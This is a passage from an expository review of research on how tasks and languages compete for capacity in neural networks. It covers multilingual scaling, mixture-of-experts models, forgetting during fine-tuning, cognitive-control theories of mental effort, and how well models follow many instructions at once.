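These figures imply that $\alpha$ is about 0.45. A model ten times as large would then have a size term about a third as large, and the loss that other languages add through this term would shrink in the same proportion. This added loss would never reach zero, because four languages raise the size term by 16% at every $N$. But that follows from the formula, in which extra parameters always help a little. We therefore can't use the formula to determine whether capacity eventually stops binding, which would require a shadow price of exactly zero.

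Interference was still measurable at 2 billion parameters. Longpre and colleagues trained models of that size on two languages in equal amounts and measured how quickly they matched a model trained on one. A score of zero means the two-language model needed as much text in the language being tested as the one-language model did, and a negative score means it needed more. The average was −0.23 for languages with the same writing system and −0.39 for languages with different ones. Most of these scores are estimates from other training runs, but in direct comparisons the scores improved as models grew. Similarity between languages mattered more here than in translation, perhaps because these scores measure the speed of learning rather than the final result.

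### More parameters without more computation

A larger network normally has more parameters and does more computation on each token, so its advantage could come from either. A **mixture-of-experts** model separates the two. Some of its layers contain several blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router selects which of them to use for each token. Adding experts increases how much the model can store while keeping the computation per token about the same.

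Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, compared models trained on 12 languages with models trained on 200. They measured the loss on the same 12 languages after both sets of models had trained on the same amount of text in each of those languages. Training on 200 languages raised this loss by an average of 0.080 in ordinary (one-expert) models, 0.032 in models with 16 experts and 0.014 in models with 32. The increase was therefore 83% smaller with 32 experts than with one. When they repeated the comparison at one model size with three random seeds, the reductions were 84%, 83% and 66%.

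This is fairly direct evidence that languages compete for stored parameters. It does not fully isolate the effect of capacity, because a router can also separate languages by sending them to different experts.

The penalty also depended on how long the models had trained. In the largest models of the main experiment, which used 590 million parameters per token, training on 200 languages at first gave better results on the original 12 than training on those 12 alone, but the results became worse as training continued. With 32 experts, this reversal came after about 2.7 times as much computation. As in the translation experiments, the amount of data a model must learn seems to determine whether it lacks capacity.

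The average loss can recover while performance in many languages is still worse. When Dag and colleagues expanded a 32-expert model from 50 languages to 200, they needed 1.92 times the original computation to restore the average loss on the first 50. At that point, 32 of the 50 were still worse than before. All of them had recovered at 2.32 times the original computation.

### Other reasons for a decline

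Adding languages can lower a model's performance even if the model has room for them. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, Rahbar (2026) trained a model with only 1.49 million parameters to turn informal spellings into standard words, such as "tmrw" into "tomorrow". A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than leaving the text unchanged. For the ten languages on which the model was useful, the average score fell from 0.316 with two languages to 0.191 with twelve, a drop of about 40%. When Rahbar kept the total training data fixed, the drop was 52%.

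Rahbar points out that the experiment does not separate the effects of limited capacity from those of reduced practice or other kinds of interference. The training settings suggest that both alternatives matter. Training lasted at most 8,000 steps of 256 words each, enough to go through the English data 58 times if the model trains only on English, but only about 7 times if it trains on all twelve languages.

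The model also received one word at a time, and its vocabulary had no symbol to mark the language. In English the informal "u" should become "you", but in Croatian "u" is an ordinary word meaning "in", so even a larger model could not get both right. English had one of the largest declines, from 0.384 on its own to 0.088 with the other eleven languages. Because all the models were the same size, we can't tell how much of this decline a larger model would have avoided.

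Larger models show hardly any decline as languages are added during post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) ran 220 fine-tuning runs on five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using up to ten languages and teaching the models either to solve mathematics problems or to write calls to external software. Each language had its own translation of the same examples, so adding a language did not reduce the data for the others. Only the 0.6-billion-parameter model got worse as languages were added. Its decline was slight, began after the first four or five languages, and affected only software calls.

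This is encouraging, but little in the experiment would have made these tasks compete for capacity. The mathematics data contained only 10,000 examples per language, very few for models of this size. The problems were also the same in every language, so practice in one helped with the others. Adding a second language to English-only training even raised the median mathematics score in English by 3.4 percentage points. In the economists' terms, these tasks are complements. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that a 1.7-billion-parameter model could learn ten unrelated skills without interference.

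### How much width do languages need?

In principle, adding languages takes very little extra width. *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) proves this for embeddings of words and texts. The proof requires that concepts have the same order of similarity in every language, that each concept be closer to its own translations than to any other concept, and that different points stay a minimum distance apart.

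Their construction gives each concept $c$ a vector $z_c$ of length 1 and each language $\ell$ a vector $u_\ell$ of length $r$, and joins the two end to end:

$$x_{c,\ell} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\,(z_c \oplus u_\ell)$$

For two concepts $c$ and $d$ in the same language, the cosine of their embeddings is

$$\frac{\cos(z_c, z_d) + r^2}{1 + r^2}$$

This rises whenever $\cos(z_c, z_d)$ rises, so the order of similarity is the same in every language. The language vectors must be close enough to keep translations near each other, but far enough apart to distinguish the languages. The number of vectors that can meet both requirements grows exponentially with the number of dimensions they occupy, so the number of extra dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Bafna and colleagues show that 30 extra dimensions would be enough for 7,000 languages.

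The proof assumes that all languages express the same set of concepts. It also counts dimensions rather than parameters. A network still has to store which words express each concept in each language, and that list grows with each added language.

Training also may not find a good arrangement, even if one exists. Bafna and colleagues trained small networks on up to 100 languages under eight combinations of training and testing conditions. In four of them, the embeddings got worse on every measure as languages were added. In the other four, the tested languages generally kept plenty of training text. Here too, insufficient training on each language could explain some of what looks like limited capacity.

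### Interference and width

Superposition makes some interference unavoidable. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how fast this interference declines as networks get wider. Suppose a layer of width $m$ represents $n$ features as directions of equal length. The largest squared overlap between any two of them is at least

$$\frac{n - m}{m\,(n-1)}$$

which is close to $1/m$ when there are many more features than dimensions. With 50,000 features, the minimum is 0.00098 at a width of 1,000 and 0.00048 at a width of 2,000. Doubling the width roughly halves it.

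Liu and colleagues then trained small networks to compress and reconstruct a large number of features. When the networks represented all the features with some overlap, the loss also fell roughly as $1/m$, largely regardless of how common each feature was, unless a few features were far more common than the rest. When the networks represented only the most common features, the loss came mainly from the features they did not represent, and it fell at a rate that depended on how common those were.

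Real language models fit the $1/m$ pattern fairly well. Liu and colleagues examined four families of openly available models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The average squared overlap between tokens in the output layer fell roughly as $1/m$. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of $0.88 \pm 0.06$.

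These exponents are close to 1, but they don't establish that overlap causes the loss. The wider models also had more layers, which improve prediction in other ways. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate, but they have no theory that predicts this. They also note that models above 70 billion parameters have grown mainly by adding layers, so width may explain less of their improvement. Tokens are also much smaller units than skills such as translating or checking a calculation, so the result does not directly measure competition between skills.

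Even if the law holds, reducing interference by widening a model requires many more parameters. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grew as the width to the power 2.52, so doubling the width meant about 5.7 times as many parameters. Some interference would remain until the layer had as many dimensions as there are features.

### Harm that persists at every width

In *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities*, Li, Ju and colleagues (2023) found that making graph neural networks wider did not fix interference between tasks. These models make predictions about the members of a network from the links between them. Each task was to predict whether a YouTube user belonged to a particular community. Training on two communities together often gave worse predictions for one of them than training on it alone.

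Li and colleagues paired one community with the partner that had harmed it most among those they plotted. They then repeatedly doubled the width of the hidden layers, from 32 neurons to 2,048. Joint training remained worse than separate training at every width. They attribute this to differences in how the communities' members are connected, which affect how information spreads through the graph.

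A single pair, chosen because it was the worst, is not evidence of how common such cases are, but it is enough to refute the general claim that a larger network removes negative transfer. Two yes-or-no tasks are unlikely to exhaust a layer of 2,048 neurons, so a lack of capacity is an implausible explanation. The network was trained on only a tenth of each community and scored on other users, so the second task may have led it to learn patterns that did not carry over to new members of the first community. Shuffling the labels of a second clothing task had a similar effect on image classifiers with plenty of capacity. More examples or a better choice of second task might help in such cases, but there is no reason to expect more parameters to help.

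### Tasks without a reward

The models in these experiments were trained on almost every task. Even a language with only 1% of the training text corresponds to a task that an employer pays little for, whereas the economic problem concerns tasks that the employer doesn't pay for at all. In the formula from Longpre and colleagues, a language with no training text has $D_t = 0$, so the text term has no finite value, however many parameters the model has.

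Dhaliwal and colleagues tested some languages left out of the fine-tuning data. Telugu was in none of the fine-tuning mixes, and the other test languages were missing from some of them. Performance in the left-out languages usually improved too. In widely used languages other than English, models did at least as well after fine-tuning on nine other languages as after fine-tuning on English and the language being tested. But the models had already been trained on many languages in pretraining, and the rewarded skill was the same in all of them. A model that gets better at solving problems in Spanish has learned most of what it needs to solve them in Japanese. Improving the rewarded skill does much less for many unrewarded qualities, such as explaining code clearly.

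A closer parallel to unrewarded work is a model that already has a skill and then trains on something else. Longpre and colleagues took models trained on about 400 languages and continued training them on just one. The loss on another language sometimes rose immediately and sometimes fell before rising. Their formula for adding languages does not cover this case.

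## When fine-tuning costs a language model a skill, is lack of room the cause?

A language model that loses a skill during fine-tuning may have run out of room for it. But training can also overwrite a skill when the network still has enough room, as it did in the small network with overlapping inputs. More parameters would fix a shortage of room, but there is little reason to expect them to prevent overwriting.

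In some fine-tuning experiments, researchers reward the model for every skill they test. In others, they train it on one skill and then test how its other skills have changed. The second kind is the closer parallel to unmeasured work.

### Rewarding several domains at once

Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model in several domains, such as mathematics, coding and chat, each with its own reward. If the network lacks room for all these skills, a model trained on every domain should do worse in each than a model of the same size trained on that domain alone.

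The experiments in *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) show little sign that lack of room causes the loss. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters. It first went through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning then produced five specialists and one generalist.

| Domain and benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Specialist | Generalist |
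|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, AIME 2024 | 56.0 | 77.7 | 81.2 |
| Mathematics, AIME 2025 | 51.3 | 70.4 | 73.4 |
| Coding, LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.2 |
| Coding, LiveCodeBench v6 | 52.0 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Science, HLE | 5.8 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| Science, GPQA-Diamond | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| Following instructions, IFEval | 79.5 | 90.9 | 93.5 |
| Following instructions, IFBench | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 |
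| Using software tools, BFCL v3 | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 |

The generalist beat the specialist on six of the nine benchmarks and fell clearly behind only in coding. It also got only about half as much training in each domain, since it trained for 1,000 steps across all domains and each specialist trained for 400. Against specialists trained for 200 steps each, it scored 4.15 points higher on average. Training in some domains also improved performance in others. For example, the mathematics specialist scored 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, well above the science specialist.

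Other researchers have found clear interference. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, open-ended chat and following instructions. When they mixed mathematics and chat, the Qwen model did worse than specialists each trained on one task. Even when mathematics made up 90% of the mix, the model was worse at mathematics than the mathematics specialist.

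Training on one domain after the other did not solve the problem. A model that learned mathematics first ended up 9.6 points below the chat specialist on chat, while one that learned chat first ended up only 1.3 points below the mathematics specialist on mathematics. Cai and colleagues explain the difference by saying that mathematics training makes the model's outputs less varied, so it then explores fewer kinds of chat answer and has less to learn from. A larger network would not necessarily explore more.

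Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, also found that a generalist did worse than the specialists in mathematics, chat and following instructions, with a smaller gap in coding. They used Qwen3-4B, which is the same size and family as the model that showed little interference, so size does not explain the different results. Both groups that found clear interference included chat among their domains, while *To Mix or To Merge* did not. The starting models and earlier training also differed, so the cause remains uncertain.

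Cai and colleagues recovered part of the loss by applying PCGrad, which removes conflicting parts of gradients, separately to each module (a building block of the network). This raised the average score by 4.3 points for Llama and 4.5 points for Qwen compared with ordinary mixed training. Earlier methods of this type often lost their advantage once researchers tuned the ordinary training properly, so the gain needs replication. If it is replicated, a lack of room did not cause that part of the loss, because the networks were no larger than before.

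### Why reinforcement learning causes less conflict

Tasks seem to conflict less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods by training adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do four tasks, taught either together or one after another.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
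|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Supervised, one after another | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Supervised, mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, one after another | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |

Zhu and colleagues report that supervised training in stages lowered scores by 23.1% on average, while reinforcement learning in stages raised them by 24.9%. Most of the decline under supervised training came from logic, where scores fell by 71%. Scores on the other three tasks fell by about 7% on average.

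In supervised training, the model improved on all four tasks when Zhu and colleagues mixed the examples, so it had room for the skills it lost when it learned the tasks in turn. It may still have been somewhat short of room, since it scored 38.9 on science with mixed examples, while a model trained only on science scored 43.5.

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by merging models. They trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks, then combined the parameter changes of two copies at a time into one network of the original size. With one common merging method, the supervised models lost 19% of their performance on average, while the reinforcement learning models lost 7.1%.

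Both groups trace the difference to how each method computes its updates. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model toward an answer from an outside source, however unlikely the model was to produce it. The reinforcement learning method in these experiments samples several answers from the model itself and weights each one by how far its reward is above or below their average. If two of four answers are right, the weights are +1, +1, −1 and −1, which add up to zero, so anything the four answers' gradients have in common cancels out. Zhu and colleagues prove that only the differences between answers can then contribute to interference with another task.

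The updates also shrink as the model masters the task. If all four answers are right, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, whereas supervised fine-tuning keeps pushing the model toward its example. On mathematics, Ren and colleagues measured an overall parameter change of 6.5 for supervised fine-tuning, 2.36 for supervised training on the model's own correct answers, and 0.78 for reinforcement learning.

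Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning noticeably changed only about 20% of the parameters, compared with 93% for supervised fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that such sparse changes in its own experiments came from a number format that rounds small updates away. Training with a more precise format produced equally good models without the sparsity. The number of changed parameters is therefore a poor measure of how much room a skill needs, and the lower percentage doesn't show that reinforcement learning takes up less.

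### Damage that the gradients do not show

Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, studied a case where reinforcement learning did cause forgetting. They trained a version of Qwen3-4B on coding, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score was 66.5 after the mathematics stage, then fell to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing.

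In a separate run on all four domains together, the cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed near zero for the model as a whole. But the two gradients consistently conflicted in some modules and consistently agreed in others, and these effects can cancel out in the total. For example, if half the modules had a cosine of −0.2 and the other half 0.2, with gradients of equal length, the overall cosine would be zero.

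The two domains also made their largest changes to mostly different neurons. For every pair of domains, fewer than 19% of the neurons in either domain's most-changed group were in both groups. But Ding and colleagues found a 51.5% overlap between the neurons most active in mathematics and those most active in question answering. Training on question answering could therefore damage mathematics without the two skills competing for storage, because it could change neurons that mathematics relied on even if mathematics training had barely changed them.

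Curvature explains how an update can do harm when the gradients don't conflict. If later training moves the parameters by $\delta$, the loss on the earlier task changes by

$$g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\, \delta$$

where $g$ is the earlier task's gradient before the move and $H$ is a weighted average of its loss's curvature along the way. After thorough training on the earlier task, $g$ is close to zero, so most of the damage can come from the second term, which the cosine leaves out. In the network with overlapping inputs, the second term accounted for the whole rise in task 2's loss from 0 to 0.36.

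Damage can occur even when the gradients of two domains agree. Lin and colleagues ran a controlled experiment 16 times, and in nine runs the two domains' gradients had a positive cosine. Some of those nine runs still showed substantial damage after the next update. Gradient measures correlated only weakly with the damage, at about 0.2 in absolute value. A measure of how far one update reversed the previous update's effect on the model's outputs correlated more strongly, at 0.40, but with so few runs the 95% interval is wide, from 0.05 to 0.69.

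### A test for lack of room

A network lacks room for two skills when no setting of its parameters lets it do both well. Researchers can rule this out by finding a setting that does, either by training the network on both skills together or by retraining it briefly on the lost skill. If the network then does both about as well as separate networks of the same size, the loss had some other cause.

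The retraining test shows that a network has room for both skills only if the network keeps the newer skill while it relearns the older one. In the one-parameter network from the discussion of gradient conflict, training on task 1 gives $\theta = 1$. Retraining on task 2 moves it to $\theta = -1$ and restores task 2 completely, but task 1's loss rises from 0 to 4. This network has no room for both tasks. In the network with overlapping inputs, retraining also restores task 2 completely, but task 1's loss rises only to 0.13. A few more rounds of alternating between the tasks would bring both losses close to zero.

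The mathematics skill that Ding and colleagues' model lost passes this test. Brief retraining raised the mathematics score from 57.7 to 66.0, close to that of a mathematics specialist. The average over all four domains rose from 64.2 to 66.4, so the other three lost nothing on average. Without any further training, Ding and colleagues also recovered 57% of the mathematics points lost to question answering by undoing a small, selected part of the question-answering update, and the question-answering score changed little.

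Failing the test does not prove that the model lacks room, because training can miss a solution that exists. Ding and colleagues also trained the model on all four domains together, and its mathematics score stayed below the specialist's. The retrained model shows that a network of the same size could do better. Without that result, lack of room would have seemed a reasonable explanation.

Sometimes a better prompt is enough to recover a skill. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that models specialized for coding might answer a question about American presidents and then continue with code, which made the answer hard to extract. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. A model that can still answer when prompted differently has not lost the fact, so Harmon and colleagues caution that some measured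 forgetting is only a failure to bring out what the model knows.

### Forgetting in networks of the same size

Networks of the same size can learn the same new task about equally well yet forget different amounts, which we would not expect if lack of room caused most forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, trying dozens of training settings, and tested it on unrelated skills. At similar performance on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their old skills, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning lost much more.

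They found that the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. A model can often do a task perfectly in many ways, some much closer to the starting model than others. Suppose a question has two right answers, and the starting model gives one 40% of the time, the other 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcement learning tends to raise both right answers in proportion, to 80% and 20%, which is a divergence of 0.69 from the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always use the rarer answer produces a model that is also always right, but its divergence is 2.30 because it gives that answer 100% of the time.

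Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a small network with about half a million parameters. They first taught it to recognize clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, using 500 pictures for each task. For an even digit, any even number counted as a right answer. They then continued training on digits alone. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever training method they used. (In language models it explained 71%.)

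They also calculated which set of right answers was closest to the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The network, the pictures and the task were the same in every case, so the difference in forgetting must have come from the choice of answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the supervised chemistry experiment with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better general skills, but the trade-off between new and old skills did not change. The researchers do not explain why a larger divergence does more damage, though they mention "implicit capacity limits" as one possibility. If such limits were the main cause, we would expect a milder trade-off in the largest model, which has almost five times as many parameters as the smallest.

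Even the choice of answers may matter less than these results suggest. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, showed that supervised fine-tuning can preserve old skills well if researchers choose the settings for that purpose. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the number of examples per step. When they lowered both on a tool-use task, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 1.03 points lower on the new skill but retained 9.27 more points on old ones.

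On chemistry questions, they chose the settings with the best sum of new and old scores. The model gained 34.6 points on the new task and lost 1.4 on the old ones. Choosing settings for the new task alone would have gained another 2.2 points on it but lost another 7.1 on the old ones. They found the same pattern in a model with 14 billion parameters and concluded that limited capacity alone does not explain forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried many settings, so tuning may not account for all the difference between the two papers.

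Questions from the American bar exam were an exception. The best settings for supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 points on them but lost 9.9 on old skills. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 3 points, the gain fell to 7.3. In self-distillation, the model practises on its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that is given the example answer. This method gained 18.5 points with the same network and within the same limit, so most of the trade-off came from the training method.

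*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) offers an explanation for the effect of the learning rate. Across four fine-tuned models with 1 billion parameters each, higher learning rates caused more forgetting at the same training loss. Doubling the step size roughly doubled how far the model's internal representations drifted but less than doubled the reduction in loss, so a model that reaches a given loss in large steps has drifted further than one that gets there in small steps.

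Two models fine-tuned on the same examples, and equally good at the new task, can keep very different amounts of an old skill, depending on the path training took. The worker's problem has no counterpart to this, because the pay rates determine how much of the unmeasured task the worker does.

### Why studies disagree about size

In some studies, larger models did forget less. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, fine-tuned models on a few languages and tested them on language pairs missing from the fine-tuning data. Within the same model family, a translation model with 615 million parameters forgot less than one with 175 million, and a Qwen model with 7 billion forgot less than one with about 500 million. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 models with the versions they were trained from, checking which individual questions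 each model had stopped answering correctly. They also found somewhat less forgetting in larger models after several common types of training.

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found no consistent relationship between a model's size and how much it forgot. They fine-tuned seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical material and measured many aspects of their behaviour. Smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly, and forgetting in mathematics was worst in the small and medium-sized models. But multilingual skills, reasoning and answer style showed no steady trend with size.

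The amount of fine-tuning data probably explains part of the disagreement. Liu and Niehues saw little forgetting with 117,000 sentence pairs and severe forgetting with 54 million, and they conclude that the ratio of model size to data is a primary factor. With the larger dataset, their smallest model had about 3 parameters per sentence pair and their 7-billion-parameter model had about 130. In the translation models that Shaham and colleagues trained from scratch, interference with Spanish appeared at around 12 parameters per Spanish pair. The smallest model in *CapTrack* had 4 billion parameters, or about 67,000 for each of its 60,000 supervised examples. If that is already plenty of room, the extra room in an 80-billion-parameter model would not help further.

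A rough calculation supports this. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters can store about 8 billion bits. Even memorizing 1,000 bits from each of 60,000 examples would take up less than 1% of that. Yet in one comparison by Thede and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by 12.7% on average. A completely full model would have to lose something to store the new material, but hardly that much.

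More data also means more training steps, which can move a model further from its starting point even if it has plenty of room. The translation results therefore don't separate the two explanations. Liu and Niehues found a large effect unrelated to model size. They fine-tuned the same small Qwen model twice, once naming the target language in an ordinary instruction and once with a special marker. On translation from English into Indonesian, which the fine-tuning had left out, the model scored 80.9 with instructions and 72.1 with markers, compared with 71.6 before fine-tuning.

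Researchers also compare models in different ways. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much of its old skills each model lost for a given performance on the new task. Thede and colleagues trained every model the same way, but training settings that suit one size may be too aggressive for another. A larger model may also already be better at the new task, so the same training would change it less. It would then forget less even if the trade-off between new and old skills were the same at every size.

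Finally, some of what *CapTrack* counts as forgetting is a change in default behavior. After supervised fine-tuning, the length and detail of answers fell by 39% in Gemma models and 36% in Llama models, but only 3% in Qwen models. A Gemma model doesn't need much storage to write a long answer, so it's more likely that the fine-tuning examples taught it a new default. No model, whatever its size, can default to both short and long answers to the same request.

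### Models that are nearly full

Lack of room causes forgetting in some models. Longer pretraining can make a model forget more when developers fine-tune it, as we would expect if it had less room. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge this explanation but argue that it is incomplete. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, which leaves the model at a point where its loss curves more sharply. The same fine-tuning step then does more damage, even if the model has room to spare.

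Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found a way to separate lack of capacity from other causes of forgetting. Before fine-tuning, they had each model generate text resembling its own training data. During fine-tuning, they penalized any change in the model's predictions on that text, measured by KL divergence. This nearly eliminated forgetting, even at high learning rates, as long as the model had spare capacity.

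They then took small language models pretrained on English and Spanish and fine-tuned them on Spanish alone. One had been pretrained for so long that it was close to its capacity. With this model, the penalty could no longer prevent forgetting without also holding back learning. The heavier the penalty, the more the model kept of what it already knew and the worse it did on the new material.

The weight on the penalty works like a pay rate for the old skill, and the nearly full model has the same kind of trade-off as a worker whose tasks compete for effort. But the penalty also makes the old skill part of the training objective, whereas ordinary fine-tuning gives it no weight.

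## Do tasks compete when a model is running, as they do in people?

Tasks can also interfere with each other after training, because a network with fixed parameters may still have trouble doing two things at once. One theory in cognitive science traces mental effort in people to the same problem. If the theory is right, interference is part of the cause of effort cost in people, as well as a possible substitute for it in machines.

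### Mental effort as a product of interference

People can walk and talk at the same time, but they can't do long multiplication while planning a grocery list. Psychologists say that tasks like multiplication and planning depend on cognitive control, the ability to direct one's thinking toward a goal. Most theories assume that control is limited and takes effort, without explaining why. *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* (Musslick and Cohen, 2021) traces the limit to how neural networks learn, whether in brains or computers.

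Two tasks share a representation if they use the same internal pattern of activity, for example the one for a written word. Sharing speeds up learning, because a new task can reuse patterns the network has already learned. But a set of neurons can hold only one pattern at a time, so two tasks that need different patterns in the same neurons will interfere with each other if they run at the same time. Musslick and Cohen argue that cognitive control prevents this interference by running such tasks one after another.

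In their example, a person who can already name colours and read words aloud learns to respond to written words by hand. Reusing the existing representation of words makes this quick to learn. But if the person then tries to name a colour while responding to a word by hand, the word also activates the habit of reading aloud, which interferes with naming the colour. The two tasks have different inputs and responses, and they conflict only because a third task, reading aloud, links them. A separate representation of words for the manual task would avoid the conflict but take longer to learn.

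*Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (Petri, Musslick and colleagues, 2017) represents this as a graph in which each task connects an input to an output. Two tasks conflict if they share an input or an output, or if a third task connects the input of one to the output of the other. The largest set of tasks without any conflict is the most the network can do at once. In 480 small networks that Petri and colleagues trained on 4 to 30 tasks each, the size of this set almost perfectly matched the number of tasks a network could do together with 90% accuracy.

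Suppose a network has ten inputs and ten outputs. If it learns ten tasks, each with its own input and output, it can do all ten at once. If it learns all 100 combinations of input and output, every pair of tasks conflicts and it can do only one at a time. A network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs that learned every combination would also be limited to one task at a time.

Real sets of tasks lie between these extremes. Petri and colleagues show that the maximum number of tasks a network can perform at once grows in proportion to its size, but the expected number grows much more slowly if the tasks aren't selected to avoid conflict. For instance, if each pair of tasks has an independent 10% chance of conflicting, five tasks have a 35% chance of being free of conflict and ten have less than 1%. Size here means the number of inputs and outputs, not parameters. More neurons would help only if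 training used them to separate the tasks.

Whether tasks compete in a network depends on how it is trained. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found the same trade-off in deep convolutional networks, which are often used on images. Whether the tasks shared representations depended on whether the network trained on them one at a time or several at once. People who practise two tasks together also get better at combining them, and Musslick and Cohen cite brain imaging that links this improvement to more separate representations.

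None of this explains why control should feel like effort. Kurzban and colleagues (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on a physical resource running out. Using limited mental capacity for one task means giving up its next-best use, and they argue that the feeling of effort reflects the value of that alternative use, which is close to the shadow price of a budget.

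Musslick and Cohen add that even when someone does one task at a time, concentrating harder on it slows the switch to another. Full concentration is therefore a poor policy for someone who has to switch often. In simulations, the best level of concentration fell as switches became more frequent.

The proposal would explain why tasks compete, as well as the cost of effort. If control makes a person do two tasks in turn, time spent on one is not available for the other. This resembles the extreme case of the economic model, in which the cost of effort depends only on total effort.

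One objection is that psychologists can explain almost any conflict between two tasks by inventing a resource that both need. Petri and colleagues avoid this circularity in their networks by measuring how similar the activity patterns are when the network does each task alone. But Musslick and Cohen knew of no direct test in people of their prediction that the amount of sharing between tasks determines how much performance suffers both from combining them and from switching between them.

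The theory also explains little about tiredness. Musslick and Cohen leave open whether fatigue comes from a similar trade-off or from the body's limited energy, the explanation in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* (2015). *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* (2019) treats energy, opportunity cost and processing limits as compatible explanations, and adds that the brain's effort-related units gradually weaken during long work. *When do we experience effort?* (2026) rejects the idea that effort signals costs. Workers also dislike some jobs because the work is dull or hurts their backs, so interference could be only one source of the cost in the economic model.

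### How many instructions can a model follow at once?

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token has to fit every instruction that applies to it. Instructions could compete in at least two ways. If the network represents features in superposition, features that are active at the same time interfere with each other. Attention heads, which draw on earlier tokens, could also cause competition because each head divides a fixed total of weight among those tokens, so more weight on one instruction leaves less for the rest.

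Counting perfect answers exaggerates this competition. A model that obeyed each instruction 95% of the time, however many there were, would obey all of 80 instructions in under 2% of its answers. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models 10 to 160 instructions at once, and by 80 instructions none of the models gave any perfect answers. That could happen even if the instructions didn't compete. A fall in the success rate for each instruction is better evidence of competition.

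Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found such a fall. She tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and used programs to check the answers. With $k$ instructions, the average success rate for each was about

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

When given eight instructions, models followed each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, gave a perfect answer less than half the time once it had seven instructions, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer.

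Vasileva concludes that separate failures add up and that instructions do not interfere, because failing one barely predicted failing another (the average correlation was 0.067). But this correlation measures only whether failures coincide. If the instructions did not compete, the success rate for each would have stayed near 72%. Its decline suggests that each added instruction makes the others harder to obey, even if no particular pair accounts for the effect.

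Some of this competition arises because instructions restrict the same text. A length limit and a request for several examples, for instance, are harder to follow together than separately, whoever is writing. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) removed this problem by giving GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a meaningless list of words with rules for replacing some of them. Each rule applied to a different word, so no rule changed the right answer for another.

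The model still made more mistakes as the number of rules grew. Kutomanov estimates from 642,430 replacements that it could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 if every word needed replacing. This is the clearest evidence here that instructions compete inside a model, although it comes from one model and does not identify the mechanism.

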